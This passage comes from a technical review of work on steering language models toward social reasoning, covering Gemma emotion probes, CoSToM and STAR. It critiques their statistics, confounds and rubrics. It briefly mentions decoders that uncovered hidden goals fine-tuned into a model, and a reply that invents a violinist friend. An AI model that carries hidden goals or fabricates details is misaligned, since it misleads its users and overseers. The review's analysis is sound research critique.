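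A control task was meant to check whether steering damages other abilities. In its stories, the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. For all twelve models, the published control scores are identical to the true-belief scores, both before and after steering, and the layers and strengths are identical too. This looks like a copying error, but either way the table provides no independent evidence about damage to other abilities.

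The backward-belief results also show less generality than they seem to, because forward-belief and backward-belief questions about Noor differ only in the story and have the same wording and the same two answers. On forward-action questions, whose answers are instead about what Noor will do, the gains were much smaller in the 13B chat model and both 70B models. Since Bortoletto and colleagues chose new layers and strengths for each kind of question, these results don't show how well one fixed setting would transfer.

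### Gemma and the 45 cognitive actions

Chulo and Joshi applied the contrastive method to Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They computed vectors at layers 14 to 30 from 752 pairs of answers, half from true-belief stories and half from false-belief ones, and tested the model on 1,000 forward-belief scenarios. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%.

Each question was scored by comparing the model's probabilities for the letters "a" and "b". The order of the answers was randomised, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored well below chance before steering and slightly below it afterwards. All 1,000 scenarios involved false beliefs, so the unsteered model was mostly naming the actual state of the world rather than what the character believed. A vector that made the model answer at random would have raised its score to 50%.

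The changed answers suggest that the effect wasn't purely random. Steering corrected 217 of the 675 wrong answers, or 32%. The net gain was 142, so it must also have made 75 of the 325 right answers wrong, or 23%. Random disturbance would probably have changed similar shares of both. However, a general push towards out-of-date answers could also produce this pattern, and the test included no true-belief stories that could rule this out.

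Chulo and Joshi don't give the steering strength or explain how they chose it, so a reader can't tell whether they tuned it on the test scenarios. They also don't mention keeping any stories out of the vector's training data. BigToM has only 200 story templates, so the 1,000 test scenarios must reuse many of them, and some of the same templates probably also appear in the 752 training pairs.

To find out what steering changed inside the model, they trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption, generating a hypothesis or identifying an emotion. They had Gemma write 700 short examples of each, then counted the layers from 10 to 20 in which each probe detected its action. A shift of +2.23 means the probe detected the action in an average of 2.23 more layers with steering than without.

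| Probe | Shift given in the abstract | Shift given in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | +2.23 | +1.73 |
| Emotion valuing | +2.20 | +0.85 |
| Questioning | −0.78 | −1.24 |
| Convergent thinking | −1.59 | −1.13 |

The two sets of figures may come from different points in the text, since Chulo and Joshi took measurements at the question, after the right answer, and after the wrong answer. Chulo and Joshi don't explain the difference. The version in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), also contains both sets.

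Chulo and Joshi conclude from these shifts that emotional understanding "mediates" the improvement and analytical reasoning does not. Their argument is somewhat plausible. Psychologists often treat theory of mind as several processes working together, and comparing a model with and without steering is a sensible way to look for them. Chulo and Joshi also cite a brain-imaging study that found shared activity patterns when people inferred feelings and beliefs. Language models learn from human writing, so they might have learned to represent feelings and beliefs together. The paper makes no claim about human thinking and calls for tests on larger models and other data.

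The paper's own results don't single out emotion, though. On average, the creative probes rose at least as much as the emotional ones at all three points, by 0.35, 0.28 and 0.24 layers compared with 0.35, 0.20 and 0.22. Of the 45 probes, the one for perspective-taking is closest to the task, but the text doesn't give its change.

### Whether the probes work on these stories

The probes were trained on first-person accounts of everyday life, each two to four sentences long. BigToM's stories are in the third person and mostly concern physical events, such as milk being swapped. Chulo and Joshi checked the probes on first-person accounts but not on stories like BigToM's. A probe for emotion perception may have learned to detect words that are common in accounts of feelings, so it is unclear what its output means on a story about a milk pitcher. Testing the probe on BigToM-style stories with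 and without emotional content would check this directly.

The probes' reported accuracy is also unclear. The main text gives an average of 0.78 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the appendix gives 0.778 for one of the worst probes and 0.988 for one of the best. These scores are hard to reconcile with that average.

The probe's training examples are texts in which somebody questions an assumption or notices an emotion, so even an accurate probe would detect descriptions of these activities. The conclusion about suppressed analytical reasoning requires detecting whether the model itself is questioning something.

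### Correlated changes and mediating ones

A change inside the model mediates the effect of steering if steering causes the change and the change causes the better answers. Other changes can be merely correlated with the improvement. For example, adding a vector shifts the output of every linear probe that isn't perpendicular to it, whether or not the model uses what the probe measures.

The two-number example from earlier shows the difference. The vector was v = (2, −1) and the strength was 0.5. Suppose an "emotion" probe reads only the first number, so steering raises it by 1. The model's answer could depend on the two numbers in either of these ways:

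| How the model computes its answer score | Effect of the full vector | Effect with the emotion part removed |
|---|---|---|
| First number minus second | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Minus the second number only | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Two thirds of the effect passes through the emotion direction in the first row, and none of it does in the second. The probe rises by exactly 1 in both rows, so we can't use that rise to determine which row describes the model.

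This problem applies to the Gemma experiment, because the steered layers (14 to 30) overlap with those where Chulo and Joshi counted detections (10 to 20). Some of the shift the probes measure is the added vector itself. Chulo and Joshi don't report a comparison with a random vector of the same length, which would show how much the probes move when accuracy doesn't improve. They also don't compare the 217 corrected answers with those that stayed wrong. If emotional processing produced the corrections, the emotion probes should have moved more in the corrected cases.

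A proper test would change the supposed mediator separately. Let v_E be the part of the steering vector that lies along the emotion probes' directions. The researchers would steer once without this part and once with only this part:

h' = h + alpha·(v − v_E)

h' = h + alpha·v_E

If emotion mediates the gain, most of it should disappear in the first case and reappear in the second. Removing an equally large part of v in some other direction should reduce the gain less. Later layers might rebuild the emotion signal from what remains, so a stricter test would also hold the emotion readings at their unsteered values in every layer.

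*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports similar tests on a different task, identifying emotions in text. The researchers set emotion features to zero and counted how many correct answers changed. To test for mediation, they removed features at an earlier stage, restored the later ones to their original values, and measured the effect on the model's score for the emotion. Removing the features generally changed fewer answers in four Gemma-3 models than in other models, especially for sadness and fear. The Gemma models may hold the same information in several places, so if a single ablation had no effect on their answers to false-belief questions, that wouldn't prove emotion was irrelevant.

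Ablation studies of theory of mind show why the comparison with other parts of the model is needed. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ranked units in 11 language models by how much more active they were on false-belief stories than on stories about out-of-date photographs. Setting the top 1% of these units to zero harmed false-belief performance no more than removing random units or the least active ones. Removing units selected with arithmetic problems harmed it more. High activity on belief stories was therefore a poor guide to which units the models needed.

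*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) got a more positive result with a similar approach in 20 models. Its design required that removing the theory-of-mind units hurt social tasks more than removing the least active units, while leaving basic language ability intact. The selected units generally helped the models work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Together, the two studies suggest that the result depends on how researchers select the units, and no one has yet run either test on Chulo and Joshi's emotion probes. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* offers a rival explanation, attributing success on false-belief questions to a general ability to detect divergence, which need not involve emotion.

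## CoSToM: training early layers to improve negotiation and persuasion

A fixed vector can correct a model's general preference for one kind of answer, but it can't make the model answer "firewood" for one camper and "water" for the next. In *CoSToM*, Li and colleagues tried to improve what a model infers from each dialogue and, through that, the replies it writes. They call their method activation steering, but it trains weights instead of adding a fixed vector. Automatic judges and people both scored the trained model's replies higher, although some of the gain may come from wording that scores well under the rubric.

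### Two copies of one model

The method uses two copies of the same model, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the encoder, reads the dialogue. The other, the decoder, answers questions about the dialogue without seeing its text. Training on a campsite negotiation works as follows:

1. The encoder processes the dialogue up to a chosen layer.
2. The decoder receives the encoder's activations from that layer, along with a question about the campers' beliefs, desires or intentions. For example, it may have to say whether each camper's desire for food, water and firewood is high, medium or low.
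3. The training program looks up the correct answer in the dataset's labels and checks how much probability the decoder gave it.
4. It computes the loss, which is large when that probability is small: loss = −log P(correct answer | question, activations).
5. It works backwards from the loss to find how each trainable number should change. This calculation, the gradient, passes through the decoder and into the encoder, where it updates LoRA adapters in the chosen layer and the layers before it.

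With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22. The decoder's weights never change, so the encoder's early layers learn to produce activations from which an unmodified copy of the model can give the right answer.

To generate dialogue, Li and colleagues keep the tuned encoder and replace the question with an instruction, such as to write the next line of the negotiation. The decoder still doesn't receive the text of the conversation, so all its information about the conversation comes from the activations.

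Li and colleagues trained on 1,335 labelled examples for negotiation and 10,355 for persuasion. They used another 334 and 2,219 to decide when to stop training, and kept 711 and 2,222 for testing. They don't say whether they kept all the turns of a dialogue in the same group. If they didn't, the scores for persuaders' desires would be too high, because a persuader's desire stays the same throughout a dialogue.

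### The method's origins in LatentQA

The idea of sending a gradient through a decoder comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trained one language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another's activations. The decoder can also control the other model. A researcher chooses a question and a desired answer, and the gradient from that answer updates LoRA adapters in the other model's early layers. Pan and colleagues state that this changes the model's weights rather than directly changing its activations. CoSToM doesn't train the decoder, and it uses the correct answer for each dialogue instead of one chosen by a researcher.

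Jafari, Hua and colleagues had already applied LatentQA to negotiation in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* (2025). They first trained decoders to report what each camper wanted. The decoder for layer 15 of Llama-3-8B got both campers' priorities right in 46 of 100 test dialogues, compared with 31 for layer 5 and 12 for layer 25. Linear probes got no more than 4 right at any of these layers, but they received only the last token's activation, while the decoders received the activations for the whole dialogue.

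The answers were not very consistent, though. The 8B decoder got the beliefs, desires and intentions in a negotiation all correct in 15.2% of cases, compared with 17.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 43.8% for people.

Jafari and colleagues then used the decoder to change what the model wrote. They took a human-written line, looked up its label, such as "wants water" or "intends to show empathy", and trained the model's layers 0 to 15 towards that label. The altered and unaltered models each wrote a replacement for the line, and three AI judges (o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) chose the version that better captured the original. The altered model won 67% of the comparisons for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 63% for the 8-billion one, where 50% would mean no improvement.

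This comparison favoured the altered model because the label described the line it had to replace, and the unaltered model had no such hint. Putting the label in the unaltered model's prompt would have been a fairer test. The altered model may also have won some comparisons because it stayed in character. In one example, the unaltered model's reply described it as a digital assistant without physical needs. Training could also make a model's replies lose the context of the conversation. For instance, one altered model replaced a camper's threat to walk away from the deal with an offer to discuss "a hypothetical scenario". Jafari and colleagues report that the results depended heavily on the training settings.

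CoSToM improves on this design because it doesn't need labels when it writes a reply. But its comparison with LatentQA is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues describe their LatentQA baseline as a system that fine-tunes the decoder, so they apparently did not test the version closest to CoSToM, which trains the other model's early layers.

### Who does the inferring

When the decoder answers correctly, either copy of the model could have worked out the answer. The encoder may have inferred that a camper wants firewood, or its activations may have preserved enough of the dialogue for the decoder to infer it. Barez and colleagues list such shortcuts among the open problems with LatentQA.

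Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with factual questions, for example about a country's currency. A Llama model given only the text answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a decoder trained to read activations. With Ministral, another small model, the text-only version scored 68% and the decoder 61%. When the decoder had stored facts that the model being read lacked, it often used those facts in its answers. *Activation Oracles* provides evidence that decoders can do more than recover the text. Its decoders, trained on a wider range of tasks, uncovered hidden goals that fine-tuning had given a model.

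In CoSToM, the two copies of the model start with the same knowledge, so mismatched facts are less of a concern. But its training rewards any activation that leads the decoder to the right answer, whether that activation contains a finished inference or just a clearer version of the evidence.

### Fine-tuning the encoder, steering the decoder

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe steering vectors and LoRA with a single formula for one step of a model's computation:

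output = (W + m₁·ΔW)·h + (b + m₂·Δb)

h is the incoming activation, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a constant bias. m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the changes to W and b. A steering vector changes only the bias, adding the same m₂·Δb for any text, while LoRA changes only the matrix, adding m₁·ΔW·h, which depends on the text.

Suppose the first number of an activation measures the evidence that a camper wants firewood, and the second measures the evidence for water. One dialogue gives (2, 1) and another gives (1, 2). Adding the fixed vector (2, 0) gives (4, 1) and (3, 2), so firewood scores higher in both. A weight change that doubles both numbers gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), which strengthens whichever item the dialogue supports. CoSToM's adapters can make changes like this doubling.

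*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" more broadly, for any update added to the activations, including trained updates that depend on the text. It shows that small changes to weights and to activations can have nearly the same effect. The two are not fully interchangeable, because a layer adds its MLP's output to the activation it receives. Changing the MLP's output weights alters only what the MLP adds, while a trained update after the layer alters the whole sum. Even by this definition, CoSToM's LoRA training counts as fine-tuning.

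Li and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model to steer another, the decoder. The word "steering" does fit the decoder, because its weights stay the same and only the activations it receives change its behavior.

Li and colleagues call the method lightweight, which is partly justified. They used LoRA with an inner dimension of 16 on all the main weight matrices in each chosen layer, which adds about 1.3 million trainable parameters per layer for Llama-3-8B. Training layers 0 to 2 would involve about 3.9 million parameters, or 0.05% of the model, compared with 42 million for adapters in all 32 layers. But a steering vector for one layer has only 4,096 numbers and requires no training. CoSToM also needs thousands of labelled answers for persuasion, and Li and colleagues kept two copies of the model in memory, using four 48-gigabyte GPUs.

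Training a model, like adding a steering vector, risks side effects. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of LoRA updates, direct weight changes and steering vectors in two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. All three methods showed a similar pattern. Stronger changes moved the model further towards the target until the effect levelled off, but made it less likely to produce coherent, relevant text.

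### What the decoder could read at each layer

Li and colleagues first used the two untrained copies to find out which layers to train. They passed activations from one layer at a time to the decoder and recorded how often it answered correctly. These are the percentages for the first camper in the negotiations. The "Base" row is apparently the model's score when it answers from the text as usual:

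| Encoder layer | Llama: intention | Llama: desire | Llama: belief | Qwen: intention | Qwen: desire | Qwen: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.0 | 39.8 | 19.6 | 8.3 | 37.8 | 20.8 |
| 0 | 12.7 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 15.1 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 15.2 | 34.9 | 28.1 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 39.0 | 23.2 | 6.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 27.1 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 24.8 | 21.5 |
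| 24 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 5.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers, but early activations may score well simply because they still contain most of the text. The pattern is also much clearer in Llama than in Qwen. On the persuasion dialogues, the decoder still identified the intentions of the person being persuaded from layer 27 in 76% of cases for Qwen, compared with 6% for Llama.

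A low score for a deep layer doesn't show that the information has disappeared. From Llama's layer 27, the decoder identified the desire of the person being persuaded in only 1.1% of cases. Random guessing among the benchmark's three options would give 33%, so the activations probably stopped the decoder from giving a usable answer at all. Jafari and colleagues trained a decoder for this purpose, and it read layer 15 of Llama-3-8B better than layer 5.

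Li and colleagues also suggest that Llama's representations of the persuader mature in stages, as in human development, because accuracy peaks at layer 2 for belief, layer 4 for desire and layer 6 for intention. The evidence for stages is very weak, because each peak is at most about one point above the next-best layer listed, and all three scores for the person being persuaded are highest at layer 0.

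After CoSToM training, accuracy on the first camper's desires at Llama's layer 24 rose from 2.39% to 51.48%. Li and colleagues describe this as rescuing information that had collapsed. It could also mean that training put the activations into a form the decoder could read. The new score is well above the 39.8% in the "Base" row, so the labels taught the model something beyond that. But the score is close to the 50.2% that Jafari and colleagues got for desires by ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, although the scoring may have differed.

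The highest score came from the persuasion dialogues, where training at layer 2 raised Llama's accuracy on the persuader's desire from 51.03% to 99.23%. Qwen scored 98.45% on this question without any training, so the question is easy, and Llama may mainly have learned the expected form of the answer.

The paper doesn't make clear whether Li and colleagues trained one encoder and read it at every layer, or trained a new one for each layer. If adapters in only the first few layers made layer 24 readable, a small early change affected all the layers that followed. If they instead trained adapters up to layer 24 to get the layer-24 score, the result shows only that training works in the layers where they applied it.

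### Scores for written dialogue

To test behaviour, Li and colleagues had each system write the next line of 100 negotiation dialogues and 200 persuasion dialogues. Half of the lines came from the middle of a conversation, a quarter from the beginning and a quarter from the end. Two AI judges, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.1, scored the replies from 0 to 1 for theory-of-mind reasoning, coherence and strategy. Three graduate students in language processing scored anonymised replies in random order. Their agreement was good, at 0.68 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

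The main alternatives were the unmodified model, a fine-tuned version of MindDial, which writes out the other person's mental state before replying, and full-layer LoRA, which also trains the decoder. All the trained systems used the same data. Each cell gives the scores from Llama-3.3-70B / GPT-5.1 / the human judges, starting with negotiation:

| Negotiation | Theory of mind | Coherence | Strategy |
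|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 0.081 / 0.179 / 0.165 | 0.315 / 0.441 / 0.430 | 0.294 / 0.472 / 0.460 |
| Llama, MindDial | 0.405 / 0.348 / 0.360 | 0.578 / 0.542 / 0.545 | 0.452 / 0.507 / 0.515 |
| Llama, full-layer LoRA | 0.245 / 0.297 / 0.310 | 0.511 / 0.542 / 0.535 | 0.467 / 0.576 / 0.560 |
| Llama, CoSToM | 0.499 / 0.467 / 0.485 | 0.629 / 0.524 / 0.580 | 0.598 / 0.571 / 0.595 |
| Qwen, unmodified | 0.017 / 0.164 / 0.140 | 0.325 / 0.438 / 0.445 | 0.277 / 0.468 / 0.450 |
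| Qwen, MindDial | 0.149 / 0.184 / 0.190 | 0.511 / 0.492 / 0.500 | 0.395 / 0.485 / 0.480 |
| Qwen, full-layer LoRA | 0.153 / 0.237 / 0.235 | 0.469 / 0.499 / 0.505 | 0.413 / 0.505 / 0.515 |
| Qwen, CoSToM | 0.751 / 0.511 / 0.565 | 0.842 / 0.528 / 0.710 | 0.835 / 0.651 / 0.680 |

The persuasion scores were higher for most systems:

| Persuasion | Theory of mind | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
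| Llama, unmodified | 0.104 / 0.259 / 0.165 | 0.433 / 0.783 / 0.520 | 0.199 / 0.529 / 0.310 |
| Llama, MindDial | 0.643 / 0.610 / 0.590 | 0.720 / 0.747 / 0.685 | 0.645 / 0.600 / 0.615 |
| Llama, full-layer LoRA | 0.628 / 0.367 / 0.485 | 0.798 / 0.864 / 0.790 | 0.651 / 0.729 / 0.670 |
| Llama, CoSToM | 0.797 / 0.703 / 0.715 | 0.811 / 0.807 / 0.805 | 0.757 / 0.744 / 0.740 |
| Qwen, unmodified | 0.109 / 0.227 / 0.145 | 0.431 / 0.788 / 0.515 | 0.190 / 0.522 / 0.305 |
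| Qwen, MindDial | 0.643 / 0.645 / 0.635 | 0.720 / 0.723 / 0.715 | 0.645 / 0.670 / 0.655 |
| Qwen, full-layer LoRA | 0.654 / 0.343 / 0.445 | 0.802 / 0.817 / 0.795 | 0.636 / 0.678 / 0.660 |
| Qwen, CoSToM | 0.802 / 0.746 / 0.760 | 0.811 / 0.888 / 0.840 | 0.713 / 0.812 / 0.795 |

CoSToM has the highest theory-of-mind score for both models, on both tasks and with all three kinds of judge, but the size of the gain depends on the judge. For Llama in negotiation, Li and colleagues highlight the Llama judge's scores, which rose sixfold, from 0.081 to 0.499. The human scores rose about threefold, from 0.165 to 0.485. In persuasion, the Llama judge's scores for MindDial are identical to three decimal places for the two base models, which looks like a copying error.

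GPT-5.1 rated Llama's replies less coherent with CoSToM than with full-layer LoRA in both negotiation (0.524 compared with 0.542) and persuasion (0.807 compared with 0.864). In negotiation, it also scored the CoSToM replies slightly lower on strategy. The human judges preferred CoSToM on all three measures, but their strategy scores for Llama in negotiation differed by only 0.035. The paper gives no margins of error, and with 100 dialogues, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

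### What the rubric rewards

The negotiation rubric gives full marks for theory of mind only if a reply uses explicit mental-state language, such as "You believe that...". A reply that implies the same understanding with a phrase like "I understand" gets 0.8. A reply with "no psychological phrasing" gets zero.

Suppose one camper badly needs firewood and the other replies, "You take all the firewood, and I'll take the water." The reply shows a good understanding of what the first camper wants, but a strict judge would have to give it zero. CoSToM trains on questions about beliefs, desires and intentions, so its activations may make the decoder mention mental states more often, which alone would raise the score.

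The human ratings don't settle whether CoSToM's replies improved in ways beyond mentioning beliefs, because the students used the same rubric. The strategy scores are better evidence, since they don't require mental-state language. According to the human judges, CoSToM raised strategy scores by 0.135 for Llama and 0.230 for Qwen in negotiation, and by more than 0.4 for both in persuasion, so its replies probably did improve in other ways. Compared with full-layer LoRA, however, its advantage in strategy was 0.035 to 0.165, about half or less of its advantage in theory of mind.

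The strategy rubrics still reward style to some extent. The negotiation rubric includes "highly cooperative language", and the persuasion rubric lists emotional storytelling and expert endorsements as advanced techniques. In one example, Alice asks Bob what professional violinists think of electric violins. Unmodified Qwen, writing as Bob, addresses Alice as Bob, and the LatentQA system starts discussing electric guitars. Li and colleagues present CoSToM's reply as accurate and empathetic. It mentions violinists' deep connection with their wooden instruments, then brings up "one of my friends, a classical violinist", whom the model apparently made up.

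No person or other model responded to these lines, so the scores can't show whether CoSToM gets better deals or changes anyone's mind. A more direct test of negotiation would compare each offer with the labels for what the other camper wants, regardless of how the offer is worded.

The tests also leave out the problem that motivated the method, the offer of water to a camper who wanted firewood. The example instructions in the paper's appendix include a reminder to consider the other person's mental state, so the dialogue scores don't show whether a model trained with CoSToM would make a suitable offer without it.

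### Why it may have beaten full-layer LoRA

Li and colleagues argue that CoSToM did better than full-layer LoRA because social reasoning is localised in a few layers, and training every layer adds noise or overwrites useful features. A simpler explanation is that full-layer LoRA trains the decoder to give short answers about mental states, and the decoder is then used to write dialogue. CoSToM leaves the decoder unchanged, so the copy of the model that writes the dialogue keeps its original abilities.

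The researchers would have to keep the decoder fixed and train different sets of encoder layers to separate these explanations. They chose the best-performing layer for generating dialogue, but they don't report the dialogue scores for the other layers or say which data they used to choose it. They also describe full-layer LoRA inconsistently: in the main text it has an encoder and a decoder, but in the appendix it is a single model that reads the dialogue and instruction together.

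Three other comparisons are missing. Passing an untrained encoder's activations to the decoder would show how much of the change comes from the two-copy design. Fine-tuning a model on the lines people wrote next would be the most obvious way to improve its dialogue. Testing a contrastive vector would show whether the task needs training.

### Claims of generality

CoSToM produced gains in two model families and in both negotiation and persuasion, with labelled training data for each kind of conversation. Li and colleagues call it a "plug-and-play" module that generalises across diverse social tasks, but they report no test of an encoder trained on negotiation and applied to persuasion, or the reverse.

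They also report no results on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested their steered Mistral model on exam questions. Switching off the adapters restores the original model, but that does not show how well the model handles other requests while they are on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explored how well the method works in social settings beyond negotiation and persuasion.

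## STAR: adding empathy and politeness vectors at single layers

The tests of CoSToM on written dialogue did not include a fixed contrastive vector. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) used such vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B more empathetic in text-message conversations and more polite when bargaining over second-hand goods. STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation) uses attribution patching to choose a layer and a span of tokens, then adds the vector only there. In the results, revised in March 2026, STAR clearly changed how the model bargained but had little effect on the deals it got. The evidence on empathy is weaker, and the largest reported gain also appeared in conversations without steering.

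### Choosing a layer with attribution patching

Chebrolu and colleagues prepared 64 short probes, each stopping just before a single word. (Their breakdown by category adds up to only 56.) In one probe, floods have destroyed entire villages and the text breaks off after "That's". The apt next word is "devastating" and the inapt one is "fine". The measure, M, is the apt word's logit (the raw score behind its probability) minus the inapt word's.

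They then paired each probe with a mismatched text, made by swapping in a neighbouring probe. Exact activation patching would copy one component's activation from the matching run into the mismatched run and recompute M. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so testing every head takes 1,024 runs per probe. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a much faster substitute, estimates all these effects from one backward pass. That pass gives the gradient, the rate at which M changes when an activation changes slightly. If a is the activation in the mismatched run and δ is the difference between the two runs, then:

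exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

attribution score = (gradient of M at a) · δ

The estimate assumes that M changes at the same rate over the whole distance δ. Suppose an activation is 1 in the mismatched run and 3 in the matching one, and M rises by 0.5 per unit at the starting point. The attribution score is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. If M stops rising once the activation reaches 2, the exact effect is 0.5. If M is instead flat at the starting point and rises later, the score is zero even though the patch has an effect.

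Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the paper that Chebrolu and colleagues cite for the technique, found two kinds of failure in which attribution patching misses important components. Kramár and colleagues therefore proposed it as a first filter, with exact patching to follow. Other researchers have found that its accuracy varies a great deal:

- In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the correlation between attribution scores and exact effects was fairly weak, with an R² of 0.27.
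- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model and warned against assuming that the estimate works across architectures.
- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2 to just four components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch rather than from the patched component itself. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of M, which requires one more backward pass. Applying it in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Chebrolu and colleagues steered.

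Chebrolu and colleagues don't report checking their chosen layers with exact patching. This would have taken little compute, because patching one whole layer at a time requires 32 short runs per probe, or about 2,000 for all 64 probes.

### What the probes located

For each behaviour, Chebrolu and colleagues added up the scores of the heads in each layer and chose the layer with the highest total. This was layer 2 for emotional support, layer 3 for emotional disclosure (talking about one's own feelings), and layers 2 and 4 for the two negotiation behaviours. These layers are much earlier than the middle layers where Panickssery and Bortoletto got their best results. Chebrolu and colleagues argue that different social behaviours need different injection points, but they use layer 2 for both emotional support and negotiation, and they don't report testing whether swapping the layers makes the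 results worse.

For the emotional probes, almost all the attribution fell on the last 15 tokens, so STAR adds its vector at the last 15 positions. Chebrolu and colleagues take this attribution pattern to mean that empathy depends on the immediate conversation. However, each probe was a 35-token instruction followed by 15 tokens of dialogue, and Llama computes each token's activation only from that token and the text before it. If two probes begin with the same instruction, their activations over those 35 tokens are identical, so the difference δ and the attribution score are both zero there, however much the instruction matters.

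Negotiation scores fell into three clusters, one at roughly tokens 12 to 20. That cluster could appear only if the texts already differed by then, so the contrast between the two kinds of task may come from how the probes were laid out.

The content of the probes causes a similar problem. A model mainly has to recognise that floods are bad to prefer "devastating" to "fine". The strongest signals for the emotional probes came from the token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model starts from) and from MLPs in layers 0 to 7, as expected if the scores mostly show where the words of the two texts differ.

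### The vectors and their strength

The steering vectors came from a separate set of longer texts. For each behaviour, Chebrolu and colleagues wrote one positive and one negative example, and GPT-4 added at least ten more of each. They computed a contrastive vector for each behaviour from these examples. The positive example of emotional support begins "That sounds really tough", while the negative one is a proposal to look at the event rationally. A vector computed from as few as 22 texts could easily include features other than empathy, such as informality.

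The counter-offer examples contain a more obvious confound. In the positive example, the buyer politely asks whether the seller would accept around $70, while in the negative one, the buyer bluntly refuses to go above $60. The vector therefore contrasts offers that differ in price as well as politeness.

To set the strength for the emotional tasks, they tried eight values on 100 conversations kept out of the final tests. They measured affect as the probability of positive sentiment from an automatic classifier, and fluency as perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means that a model predicting the text is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

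| Strength (alpha) | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 90 |
| 4.0 | below the peak | 450 |

They chose 2.0 because going to 2.5 added only 0.04 to the sentiment score but raised perplexity by 35. Even at 2.0, perplexity was three times the unsteered value, although the 2025 version of the paper calls the effect negligible. Any unusual reply will raise perplexity, even a well-written one, but this is a large change.

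Positive sentiment is also a questionable measure of empathy. A good reply to someone whose father has died is sad, but a cheerful reply would score higher for sentiment. Chebrolu and colleagues chose the strength that made replies most positive with acceptable drawbacks, which may have encouraged the excessive warmth they later found.

### Ratings of single replies

The emotional tests used real text-message conversations, in which the model wrote one person's next reply. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each reply, scored a sample from 1 to 5. The last column compares each overall score with STAR's. It gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, adjusted for the 30 comparisons that Chebrolu and colleagues made:

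| Method | Replies rated | Content | Fit with context | Emotional quality | Naturalness | Overall | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 46 | 3.68 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.53 | – |
| Steering everywhere | 17 | 3.04 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 0.031 |
| Unsteered | 13 | 2.87 | 2.42 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.54 | 0.115 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12 | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.026 |

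STAR scored almost a full point higher than the unsteered model, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. With 13 unsteered replies, the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to nearly two points. Chebrolu and colleagues also compared the ratings as independent samples, which suggests that each method's replies came from different conversations, and one method's conversations may have been easier. They acknowledge that the samples are too small to detect moderate effects and call the significant results suggestive.

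It is strange that the prompted model came last, because it had detailed instructions to be supportive. In the tuning conversations, sentiment and perplexity were exactly the same with these instructions as with no prompt. Chebrolu and colleagues call the steered model "LLaMA 3.1-8B" but its conversation partner "Mistral-7B-Instruct". If they steered the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions, the prompt probably couldn't have worked. It would then be much harder for STAR to outperform the instruction-tuned version.

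The automatic measures, taken over about 11,000 conversations, changed very little. The share of positive words minus the share of negative words rose by 0.014 (1.4 words per 100) for emotional support and by 0.004 for disclosure. The proportion of replies expressing gratitude rose by about two percentage points. An index of empathy-related words, in categories such as "help" and "listen", rose by 0.011 for support and 0.013 for disclosure. All of these changes were statistically significant, but even tiny differences would be significant with so many conversations.

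### The steer-everywhere comparison

Chebrolu and colleagues attribute STAR's lead over steering everywhere to its choice of where to add the vector. For the comparison, they added the same vector at every layer and token position. They report choosing the strength for STAR but don't report a separate search for the steer-everywhere version, so that version probably didn't run at its best strength.

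At the same strength, STAR and the all-layer version apply very different amounts of steering. With a strength of 2, STAR adds 2v once at each steered position. Adding 2v at all 32 layers puts a total of 64v into the residual stream, before counting any effect on later computation. The best strength for the all-layer version is probably much lower. The vector also came from activations at a single early layer, and the same direction may represent something else at layer 25.

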